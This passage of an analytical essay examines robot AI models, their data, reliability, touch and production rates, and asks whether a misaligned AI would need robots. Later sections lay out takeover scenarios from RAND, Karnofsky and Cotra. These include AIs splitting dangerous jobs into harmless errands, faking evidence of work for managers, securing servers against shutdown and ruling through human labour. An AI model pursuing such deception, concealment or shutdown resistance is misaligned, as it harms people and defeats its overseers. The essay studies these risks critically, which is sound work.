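| Planner | Chooses the next subtask | Every few seconds |
| Action model | Sets target positions for arms and hands | 50 positions a second in π0.7; 200 a second in Helix 02 |
| Body controller | Keeps the robot balanced and drives its joints | 1,000 commands a second in Helix 02 |

The fastest layer, Helix 02's body controller, is also the smallest. It has ten million parameters, 1/500 as many as π0.7. Figure reports that the controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

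The planner is the part most like a chatbot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind's robotics team, gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the travel itinerary and weather forecast, then tells the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this into movements lasting a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes into smaller ones, such as moving the gripper to the left. It can first write these steps in ordinary language, so an engineer can read what the robot is about to do.

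In this design, the planner calls the action model as a tool, much as it would call a web search. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the company's newer planner can pass instructions to any vision-language-action model. Progress in general-purpose AI should therefore improve the planning layer fairly quickly. It will do less to improve control of the robot's hands, which depends on physical data that chatbots don't need.

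The design also weakens claim 5 of the robot image, that each body holds one mind. A single version of Gemini Robotics 1.5 controlled a pair of light arms, a pair of industrial arms and the humanoid Apollo. The model may also run outside the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

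Robot makers can now rent such models too. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service for this. Customers upload recordings from their robots, have the company adapt a model to them, and then connect the robots to its servers. A rival startup, Generalist, opened a waiting list for a similar service on the same day, 13 October, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

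Cutting the internet connection of a robot that runs this way would stop it from receiving new movements. That wouldn't work on a robot with a model such as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself.

### Why physical data are scarce

Chatbot developers could start with text that people had already written. Robot developers had no similar archive of joint positions and grip forces for everyday tasks, so they have had to create most of their data.

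For RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, people remotely controlled the robots through more than 130,000 short tasks, such as opening a drawer, or fewer than 30 tasks per robot per working day. If the recording of each task contained 50 commands of eight numbers, the collection would total about 52 million numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, nearly 6,000 times as many. Numbers and tokens aren't equivalent, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

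Teleoperation produces very useful data because it records the exact commands that completed the task. But it is slow, since every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and a robot's. The roboticist Benjie Holson points out that operators also get little sense of touch through the controls, so they can't demonstrate tasks that depend on touch.

Videos of people are much easier to collect, but they don't show how hard a hand is gripping, and human hands differ from robot hands. The startup Nature Will (2026) says it trained its first model on over a million hours of first-person human data, equivalent to about 500 years of full-time work.

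Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything. Figure trained Helix 02's body controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. It varied the conditions between environments so that the controller would cope with the real world. Progress in general-purpose AI also helps robots through simulation. According to UA.News, Google DeepMind used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to create thousands of simulations from real camera data for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

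Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot fails many times while it practises. Ai and colleagues found a way to train the model on these failed attempts as well. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. When they run the model, they ask for a quality of five and no mistakes.

Researchers tested the method on laundry folding by training eight versions of the model on progressively larger and worse sets of recordings, with and without the labels. Versions trained with labels kept improving as poorer recordings were added, while those trained without them could get worse. If the method works more widely, robots that often fail can still supply useful data, which would help explain why Tesla would build robots mainly to collect data.

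*Gemini Robotics 1.5* calls humanoid data "scarce" and reports that Apollo, a humanoid, gained more than the other two robots from recordings of different machines. However, a training method for transferring skills between robots helped Apollo less, possibly because its body differs so much from the others. At least in Google DeepMind's data in 2025, AI had the least experience of controlling humanoids, the kind of body in the robot image of AI danger.

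### Results in unfamiliar settings

The results below all come from the companies that built the models, not from independent tests. They vary in quality, since some companies ran planned experiments and counted the failures, while others published a video of a success. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* recommends taking the past year's demonstrations with "a large grain of salt" because robot AI still seems very limited, though that could change quickly.

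In some of the most detailed experiments on generalisation, Ai and colleagues tested the model π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than its two predecessors did.

They also told the robot to do the opposite of what it had seen in training, by putting rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin. The earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and follow their training. π0.7 did much better, so it was responding to the instruction instead of just repeating what it had learned in training.

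Another experiment tested whether skills transfer between robot bodies. The company had collected its laundry data mostly on small, light arms, and none on a pair of much longer and heavier industrial ones. π0.7 folded a T-shirt with the industrial arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The model held the cloth in a way that suited the larger arms and differed from how operators usually held it with the small ones. The result is impressive, but the people were controlling an unfamiliar robot remotely, so it doesn't mean that π0.7 folds as well as a person using their own hands.

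The robot couldn't do longer unfamiliar tasks without help. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone simply asked it to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained the planner on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person's help.

π0.7 often succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at tasks it was trained on, and in 60–80% of attempts at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that it may contain similar movements under another label.

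Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, is more relevant to the human shape because it controls a humanoid's whole body. Earlier versions moved only the upper body, for work at a table (Google DeepMind, 2026). Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports the company's success rates.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid with one type of hand | Pick objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
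| | Pick objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid with another type of hand | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Close a zip bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Two industrial arms with grippers | Precision insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort different tools into sets | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

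The humanoid failed more than half the time when it had to pick something up from the floor, an ordinary request in a home. The industrial arms did better on average, but they were tested on different tasks, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the robot's body.

Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, announced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on 10 November. Google says the new version's success rate was 30–100% higher in laboratory tests. If that range applied to screwing in a light bulb, the rate would rise from 36% to between 47% and 72%. Google also reports that Apollo 2 humanoids running the model assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories with 96% success. Parada said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific jobs and the ability to do many different ones. The 96% is therefore a poor guide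 to how well Apollo would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Generalist's results suggest that more data can raise reliability. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that the company's GEN-1 model, which had over 500,000 hours of data, averaged 99% on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous model. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. After researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, they replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot used that to sweep. Generalist compares a short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, so the method may not work for completely new skills.

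Figure's best-known demonstration is harder to assess because the company didn't say how many attempts it made or how many failed. A humanoid running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, carrying out 61 actions in four minutes without human help. It closed a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. Figure released the video on 27 January 2026, according to *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026). The video shows that the robot can do the job, but not how often it succeeds. Figure's later home tests, with a 56% success rate, are better evidence of that.

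An independent test would need outsiders to choose the rooms and tasks, count every attempt and record every human intervention. Open testing frameworks such as the one by Leet and colleagues could make this easier, and the new rental services could give outsiders access to the models.

### Do humanoids need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that this approach can give humanoids skilled hands at all (*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, 2025).

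1. The case for humanoids is that they will do any manual job a person can do, so they need hands about as skilful as a person's.
2. Human skill depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.
3. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw signal into a suitable form. For speech, they used methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what listeners need to hear.
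4. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
5. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training robots on videos of people, which leave touch out. More of the same data won't supply what is missing.

Brooks concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks thinks investors in humanoids are wasting their money. Brooks has built robots for decades and sold thousands of them to factories. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

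He illustrates the second step with an experiment from a Swedish laboratory. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long to light one. She managed it using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, so fingertip touch wasn't strictly necessary. A robot starts from a worse position, because the woman could still feel the forces in her muscles and had learned to handle small objects while her fingertips still worked.

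The third step is weaker, because it generalises from three successes. Even if touch data needs special processing, engineers may work out how to do it in a decade or less. A robot also has indirect evidence of contact. It can see cloth bend, and if a joint stops short of its target position, something is probably pushing back.

One reply is that many tasks don't need touch. Holson, who works with Brooks, says a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by pinching the cloth and watching what happens, with a precision of one to three centimetres. The π0.7 results support him. The robots in those experiments all had simple grippers with two parallel jaws, yet they peeled vegetables, made espresso and turned a shirt inside out.

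This reply supports the case for robots in general more than the case for humanoids. None of the robots in the π0.7 experiments was a humanoid. If two-jawed grippers can do most useful work, AI doesn't need human-like hands to act in the physical world, which supports claim 1 of the robot image and weakens claim 2. Brooks could accept all of this, because he was criticising the idea of a human-shaped machine that can do every human job.

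Another reply is to give the robot a sense of touch, which Figure did within months of Brooks's essay. The robot in the Helix 02 demonstrations has palm cameras and fingertip sensors, which Figure says can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure's videos show the robot unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill from a box and pushing exactly five millilitres from a syringe. The company credits the new sensors for these skills, so it now seems to agree with Brooks that vision alone isn't enough for such tasks. It published no success rates for these tasks either.

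The light-bulb results from Gemini Robotics 2 also fit Brooks's argument. The same robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A person screwing in a bulb can feel when the thread catches, while unscrewing one requires much less alignment. Touch may not be the whole explanation, since fitting things together is usually harder than taking them apart, even with good sensors.

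Google has since shown Apollo 2 tying a bow with five-fingered hands, which is difficult because ribbon changes shape as the robot handles it. Results like these seem to cast more doubt on Brooks's timescale than on his claim that touch matters. Holson's 15 proposed household challenges for humanoids would be a stricter test. They include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

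### Why small failure rates add up

A success rate of 99% sounds high, but a long job gives a robot many chances to fail. If every step has the same probability of success *p*, failures are independent, and the robot can't recover from any of them, the probability of completing *n* steps is

P(complete job) = *p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37. The robot would finish only 37% of its hundred-step jobs.

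| Success per step | 10 steps | 61 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| 96% | 66% | 8% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 54% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 90% |

The middle column matches the number of actions in Figure's dishwasher demonstration. A robot that couldn't recover from errors would need to succeed at almost 99% of its actions to have an even chance of finishing. Figure says Helix 02 does recover, so its success rate per action could be lower. It could also be lower if the company filmed several attempts and published the best.

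A robot is much more likely to finish a long task if it can recover from mistakes. Suppose it succeeds at 99% of steps, notices half of its failures and retries those steps once. Its chance of finishing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 60%. If it notices every failure, the chance is about 99%. This is why developers work on detecting success as well as on movement. Innovation Post reports that the planner in Gemini Robotics 2 was 91.3% accurate at identifying when to stop or complete an action, but only 57.4% accurate at judging how far a task had progressed.

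Real failures are often not independent either. A robot might succeed at every step in well-lit kitchens and at 98% of steps in dark ones. If half of the kitchens are dark, the average is 99% per step, but the robot finishes about 57% of its hundred-step jobs. All of its failures happen in the dark kitchens, so an owner with a well-lit one would find it very reliable.

If the 96% reported from the Mercedes-Benz factories is a rate per part, a robot that handled one part a minute would fail about once every 25 minutes. One person could perhaps look after several such robots, but the factory would still need some workers. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing the last 4% would be difficult.

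These numbers matter most for dangers that involve long periods of work. The robot workforce in Turchin's scenario would have to run power stations and chip factories for years without people, so it would need extremely low failure rates or very good ways to recover from failures. But an injury may take only one movement. A robot that fails at almost half of its household chores can still pour boiling water on someone, and it may do so because it failed at a chore.

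## Whether an AI could rely on people instead of robots

Today's robots are unreliable, but that would matter little to a misaligned AI that could get people to do its physical work. People already drive trucks, run power stations and repair machines, and if an AI could rely on them indefinitely, robots would add little to the danger. But if people would eventually refuse, or if the AI wanted a world without them, it would need machines, and how fast factories can build robots would matter a great deal.

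Whether an AI could rely on people instead of robots depends on whether it is trying to do serious damage, seize power, keep power, or survive after humanity has died out. Each of these is harder to do without robots than the one before, but only the last clearly requires robots or something that can do their work.

### Hiring people to do damage

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already pay people for physical work. RentAHuman, an online marketplace where agents hire humans, opened in February 2026. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. The site now claims over 787,000 profiles on its front page, *Hire humans for any task*.

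These figures count sign-ups, not work done. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that when the site had about 81,000 workers, it had only around 80 active agents, and few of the workers had connected the digital wallet they needed to get paid. The early jobs were trivial. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described one agent offering $100 for someone to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it, and called the platform probably a gimmick. Still, another job was to collect a registered parcel from a post office, which a person can do without knowing what is in it.

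A hostile AI could hide its purpose the same way, by splitting a dangerous job into harmless errands for different people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that filters on such marketplaces must consider combinations of tasks that look harmless individually. It also cautions that the early findings of abuse come from a single platform, RentAHuman, over a short period, so nobody knows how common the problem is.

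Strangers hired as accomplices can make mistakes, keep the money or call the police. But a robot collecting a parcel would attract attention, and for most errands a person is cheaper and more capable. An AI whose only goal was to do damage would have little reason to wait for better robots.

An AI might not need robots even to cause the most extreme damage. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, describes how he and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could kill everyone. They concluded that the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

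Vermeer's team found that such an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its own actions, and be able to carry on without people. It would therefore depend on human help at the start but have to manage without it by the end, because causing extinction would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control could order one part of the population to kill another, and that it would be in no hurry. This is a good answer to the problem of reaching isolated survivors, but it doesn't explain who would run the power stations once everyone was dead. An AI with unlimited time could, however, have robots built before then.

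### Seizing power through human allies

To seize power, an AI would have to do more than hire people for a few errands, because people would try to switch it off. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes how a group of AI systems might prevent this. He imagines several hundred million copies of a system about as capable as a person, working together against humanity.

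The copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place with servers that humans won't shut down. They might get one in several ways.

- Human allies could buy the property, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice anything wrong. Besides bribes and threats, the AIs could offer these allies honest promises of good treatment later.
- The AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the evidence of their work, so that managers thought they were making money for the firm.
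- If armed forces had already put AI in charge of many drones, the AIs could use them to defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government.

From the headquarters, the AIs would earn money, recruit more allies and develop weapons until attacking them looked too dangerous. Karnofsky also expects them to set up robots that manufacture military equipment, and perhaps to get people to build robots with hidden back doors. But people would do the early physical work, and an AI could also take over machines that people had built for their own purposes. RAND raises the possibility that a single software update could one day make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

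The plan depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs cooperate with one another. If some of them reported the others, the human allies would face arrest before the headquarters was safe. The plan also requires abilities that experts did not think AI had in early 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Robots could be one of those real-world systems, but the list doesn't include a body, and a system could have most of these abilities on a server.

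### Keeping power with a human workforce

An AI that had seized power would still need electricity, repairs and new chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while people did key physical tasks for them. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour. Their subjects could in principle refuse to work all at once, but they usually find it hard to organise, and an AI that could monitor every conversation might make organising even harder.

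In a debate with Cotra published by Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees that such a society is possible in theory. An AI would make all the major decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would do exactly what it told them. He expects AI to be able to run a society this way at least a decade before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

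This arrangement is an extreme form of *AI-directed human labour*, physical work that people do on instructions from an AI system. It could also develop peacefully, because employers would profit from it. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe it as the first of three stages of rapid industrial growth. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. In the third, very small machines do the building. AI-directed human labour comes first because it requires better AI but not better robots.

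Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2× | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken over move to physical work |
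| All three together | about 10× | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

The multiplication assumes that the gains are separate, but some probably overlap. A top firm may do well partly because it hires the best workers, so the table may count the same advantage twice. Good firms also tend to have good machines, which an AI couldn't supply through an earpiece. Twice as many workers won't double output unless they also have more tools and materials. If each gain were half as large, output would rise by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5. Davidson and Hadshar present the work as a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of the gains.

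Even a factor of 4.5 would let a country whose workers accepted AI direction out-produce much larger rivals without any new robots. An AI that controlled that country would gain the same advantage. Humans would do all the physical work, so the robot image would be a poor guide to this danger, and a picture of a worker with a camera and an earpiece would illustrate it better.

Such a regime would be vulnerable because its workers could stop working, but it would become less vulnerable as the AI needed fewer of them. Cotra points out that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough to sustain them. Robots could therefore make an AI much harder to remove even without replacing every worker. A general strike by 30 million people could stop an AI that depended on all of them, but not one that needed only 3,000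 and could guard or bribe them.

### When AI could do without people

An AI would need robots, or some substitute for them, to survive without humans. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She adds that the robots must already be in place, because an AI that could in principle run a power station might lose power before it had built the machines to do so.

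Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten (by early 2036). Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. Both expect it eventually, and they disagree mainly about whether it is an urgent problem or one for the second half of the century.

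#### Brains or bodies

Part of the disagreement is about why humanoids aren't more useful yet. Cotra suspects that the AI controlling them limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, a better model could make many existing robots useful almost at once, much as better software turned cars with sensors into driverless taxis.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious limitation too. He mentions the sensitivity of the human hand, which is close to Brooks's argument about touch. But he says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people gave machines bigger knobs. So his forecast seems to depend less on dexterity than on cost and durability.

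#### Repair

A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee contrasts this with a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory. Such a robot might perform brilliantly in a demonstration and still be useless as a replacement for a worker. He thinks self-repair may even require a different kind of technology. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird does.

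Cotra replies that AI might skip conventional robots. Very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop small, perhaps partly biological, machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably succeed, but thinks it could take decades. If AI took this route, humanoids would be irrelevant to the last stage of the danger, even if Cotra's dates were right.

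#### Unwritten know-how

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents a particular fault in a particular machine. An AI that had read every textbook would have the same problem.

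Cotra answers that companies would profit from automating this work, so they would train AI on the missing knowledge before any disaster. She also argues that more intelligent AI would learn faster by trial and error, so it could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then improve.

Companies already pay for recordings of simpler manual skills. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they work. This supports Cotra's point about incentives, but millions of people can wash dishes, while perhaps a few dozen know how to fix a given chip-making machine. Lee also suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. If so, the jobs left for people would be unusual repairs, which are the hardest to record and practise.

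#### The number of people still needed

Cotra asked Lee about an easier milestone, in which millions of robots do most of the work and only thousands of people are still needed. Lee said thousands would be too few because the remaining tasks are spread all over the world. If an AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile and a robot can do 99% of the mining, someone still has to be there for the other 1%. Workers who climb poles to replace cables or crawl under buildings to connect them also can't be in two places at once. Lee's first guess was tens of millions of people, though he later said he didn't know the exact number.

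Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, so the two disagree mainly about how quickly that number will fall. Nobody has calculated it, and Cotra would like researchers to map every step of AI production and record which parts people still do. She also notes that, for a time, nobody may be able to tell whether the last few human workers are irreplaceable.

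#### The speed of adoption

Even capable machines can spread slowly. About six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, which makes small delivery robots on wheels, and wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. He saw no need for a technical breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also cites the driverless taxi company Waymo, which expanded slowly even after its technology worked.

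Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. AI companies adopt new technology eagerly and don't need to win over ordinary consumers. But the mines and power companies that supply them may be more like Lee's examples, and self-sufficiency would require them to automate too.

#### What would change their minds

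Asked what they would look for over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee gave overlapping answers.

| Observation | How it would count |
|---|---|
| General-purpose robot control stops improving | Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer |
| Robotic hands improve steadily | Cotra would want this on a graph, beside the number of humanoids made |
| Automation takes over more steps in making chips and power | Supports Cotra's dates, whether the robots are specialised or general |
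| Humanoid numbers rise quickly, even with mediocre robots | Lee would take it as a sign that he was wrong |
| Humanoids become cheaper and easier to repair faster than expected | Lee would move towards earlier dates |
| Robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear | Lee would conclude that people still have an essential role |

Lee pays special attention to humanoids because he expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to a person. Only a robot that can replace that person would remove the need for people, so he calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". The human shape therefore matters more than its share of robot production suggests. Lee would learn far more about whether AI can do without people from a thousand humanoids hired for odd jobs in mines than from a thousand new drones.

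Results from 2026 support Cotra on some of these tests. Humanoid shipments in the first half of the year were several times higher than a year earlier, and the models that control robots clearly improved. But most buyers didn't want humanoids for productive work, so shipments are weaker evidence about replacing workers than Lee's test assumed. The most important figure for his argument would be how long a humanoid works between repairs, but manufacturers have published very little about that.

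### How fast robots could build more robots

If robots did become good enough to replace people, they could also build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the world's stock of robots would then double about once a year at first, while the latest doubling took six years. They used two methods, both of which assume today's physical technology, plentiful AI to run it, and robots that AI can control as well as people control their bodies.

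One method estimates how quickly industry could double its own buildings and equipment. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to double them if they made nothing else. Forethought then assumes that AI would make the factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the time to a year or less. It leaves out the cost of human labour, arguing that running the factories day and night would more than make up for it.

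The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to earn the cost of its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do work worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to build, then

payback time = $100,000 ÷ $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think the five-month estimate is too low, because a growing robot population would need new factories and building those quickly is expensive. They raise it to between one and two years. Free AI labour in design and management might halve that, to about a year or less.

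The note gives two different estimates of how long a robot population would take to double. The estimate in the main text is on the order of a year, but in the appendix the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Ten doublings, enough to multiply the population by about a thousand, would take ten years at the first rate and perhaps thirty at the second.

The payback calculation also leaves out Lee's point about repair. If the robot in the example wore out after four months, it would have earned only $80,000, too little to buy a $100,000 replacement. The robot population would shrink however well the robots did their jobs. A robot that lasted ten years would earn its cost 24 times over, and wear would hardly affect growth at first. The estimate of a yearly doubling therefore applies only to robots much more durable than the one Lee describes.

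Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first robots in this stage to be humanoid so that they can use existing equipment. They think it would later be more efficient to redesign the equipment and the robots together. If they are right, humanoid robots would be common while robots take over physical work and might then become rare.

### How fast people could build robots

Robots can't multiply by themselves until people have built a great many of them. Denain and Rivière studied the period before that point for Epoch AI. They largely set aside robots that build robots and assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the factories.

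Building a new factory in China takes six to nine months with an unlimited budget, but more often 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes over two years, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take around 40,000 people, and operating them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Those numbers are small for a world economy, so factories would delay the growth more than limit it.

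Reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, are a tighter limit. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière use contains six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers each year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would lower the limit to around 170,000 a year.

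This ceiling should rise, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and it could grow much faster if demand surged. In their scenario, robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

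A simple example shows what these limits mean. Suppose that factories make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly what Counterpoint expects, and that output then doubles either every year or every six months. The number made from the start of 2026, after *t* years, is

- 50,000 × (2ᵗ − 1) if output doubles every year, and
- 50,000 × (4ᵗ − 1) ÷ 3 if it doubles every six months.

| Year | Made that year, yearly doubling | Total by year's end | Made that year, six-month doubling | Total by year's end |
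|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 800,000 | 1.05 million |
| 2029 | 400,000 | 750,000 | 3.2 million | 4.25 million |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1.55 million | 12.8 million | 17.05 million |
| 2031 | 1.6 million | 3.15 million | | |
| 2032 | 3.2 million | 6.35 million | | |
| 2033 | 6.4 million | 12.75 million | | |

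The total reaches ten million in August 2033 with yearly doubling and in August 2030 with six-month doubling.

If humanoid output doubled every year, it would stay within Epoch's limits through 2030. Output that year would exceed the limit set by today's supply of reducers, but that limit should be at least four times as high by then. At the end of 2030, factories would be making about 1.1 million humanoids a year, which is below the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand.

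Doubling every six months soon becomes implausible. In 2029 factories would make more than 3 million a year, the top of that range, and by the end of 2030 they would be making about 24 million a year, well above the level that would take unusual luck. If output followed this path through 2028 and then stayed at 3 million a year, the total would reach ten million at the end of 2031. Humanoid production has doubled that fast before, but only from a very low level.

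Ten million robots might not be enough to replace the people an AI needs. Working three shifts a day, they could do the work of perhaps 30 million people, which is within the "tens of millions" that Cotra and Lee mention. But they could replace that many people only if every robot had the right skills and was in the right place, including the mine in Chile.

The example also helps explain why their forecasts differ. Yearly doubling would produce about 51 million humanoids by the start of 2036, so Cotra's date doesn't depend on an absurd number of robots. It would produce 100 million by the end of 2036, about 11 years after the doubling starts. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and 100 million or more affordable robots, so he isn't assuming especially slow factories. But he thinks those years haven't begun, because the prototype doesn't exist yet.

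All these totals include robots that have since been scrapped. If every humanoid wore out after one year, only about half of the ten million built by August 2033 would still be working. Wear reduces the workforce less while production is growing rapidly, because most of the robots are new at any given time. Once growth stopped, wear would limit the size of the workforce. If factories made 3 million robots a year and each lasted one year, there would never be more than 3 million at work.

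## How software faults and intrusions can reach a robot

Ten million robots would help a hostile AI only if it could control them, and control depends on software. This complicates the objection that the danger from AI lies in software and not in bodies. If a robot gets its movements from a model on a network, an error or a break-in on a distant server can make the robot's arm hit someone, so the danger lies in both the software and the body. How easily this can happen depends on the safeguards between the server and the arm.

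### Four layers between a server and a person

*From bits to atoms*, which appeared in September 2026, divides a robot and everything connected to it into four layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data | Servers, training data, updates, and the links between a fleet and its shared model | Bad recordings change how the next version of the model behaves |
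| Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning and control, including vision-language-action models | The model plans a movement through a space where someone is standing |
| System and middleware | The operating system, drivers, and middleware, which passes messages between the robot's programs | A false or late command reaches the motors |
| Physical interaction | Sensors, motors, brakes and power supply | A worn brake fails to hold a heavy load |

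A robot can injure someone only through its physical layer, but the fault may start in any layer. Faults also travel upwards through the layers. If a sensor falsely detects an obstacle, for example, the planning program may command a sudden stop.

Engineers traditionally separate *safety*, which concerns accidents, from *security*, which concerns deliberate attacks. *From bits to atoms* argues that the two often converge in embodied AI, because a stray reflection and an attacker's signal can fool the same sensor and cause the same collision. A safeguard that stops the robot's arm in time prevents the collision in either case.

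### One fault, step by step

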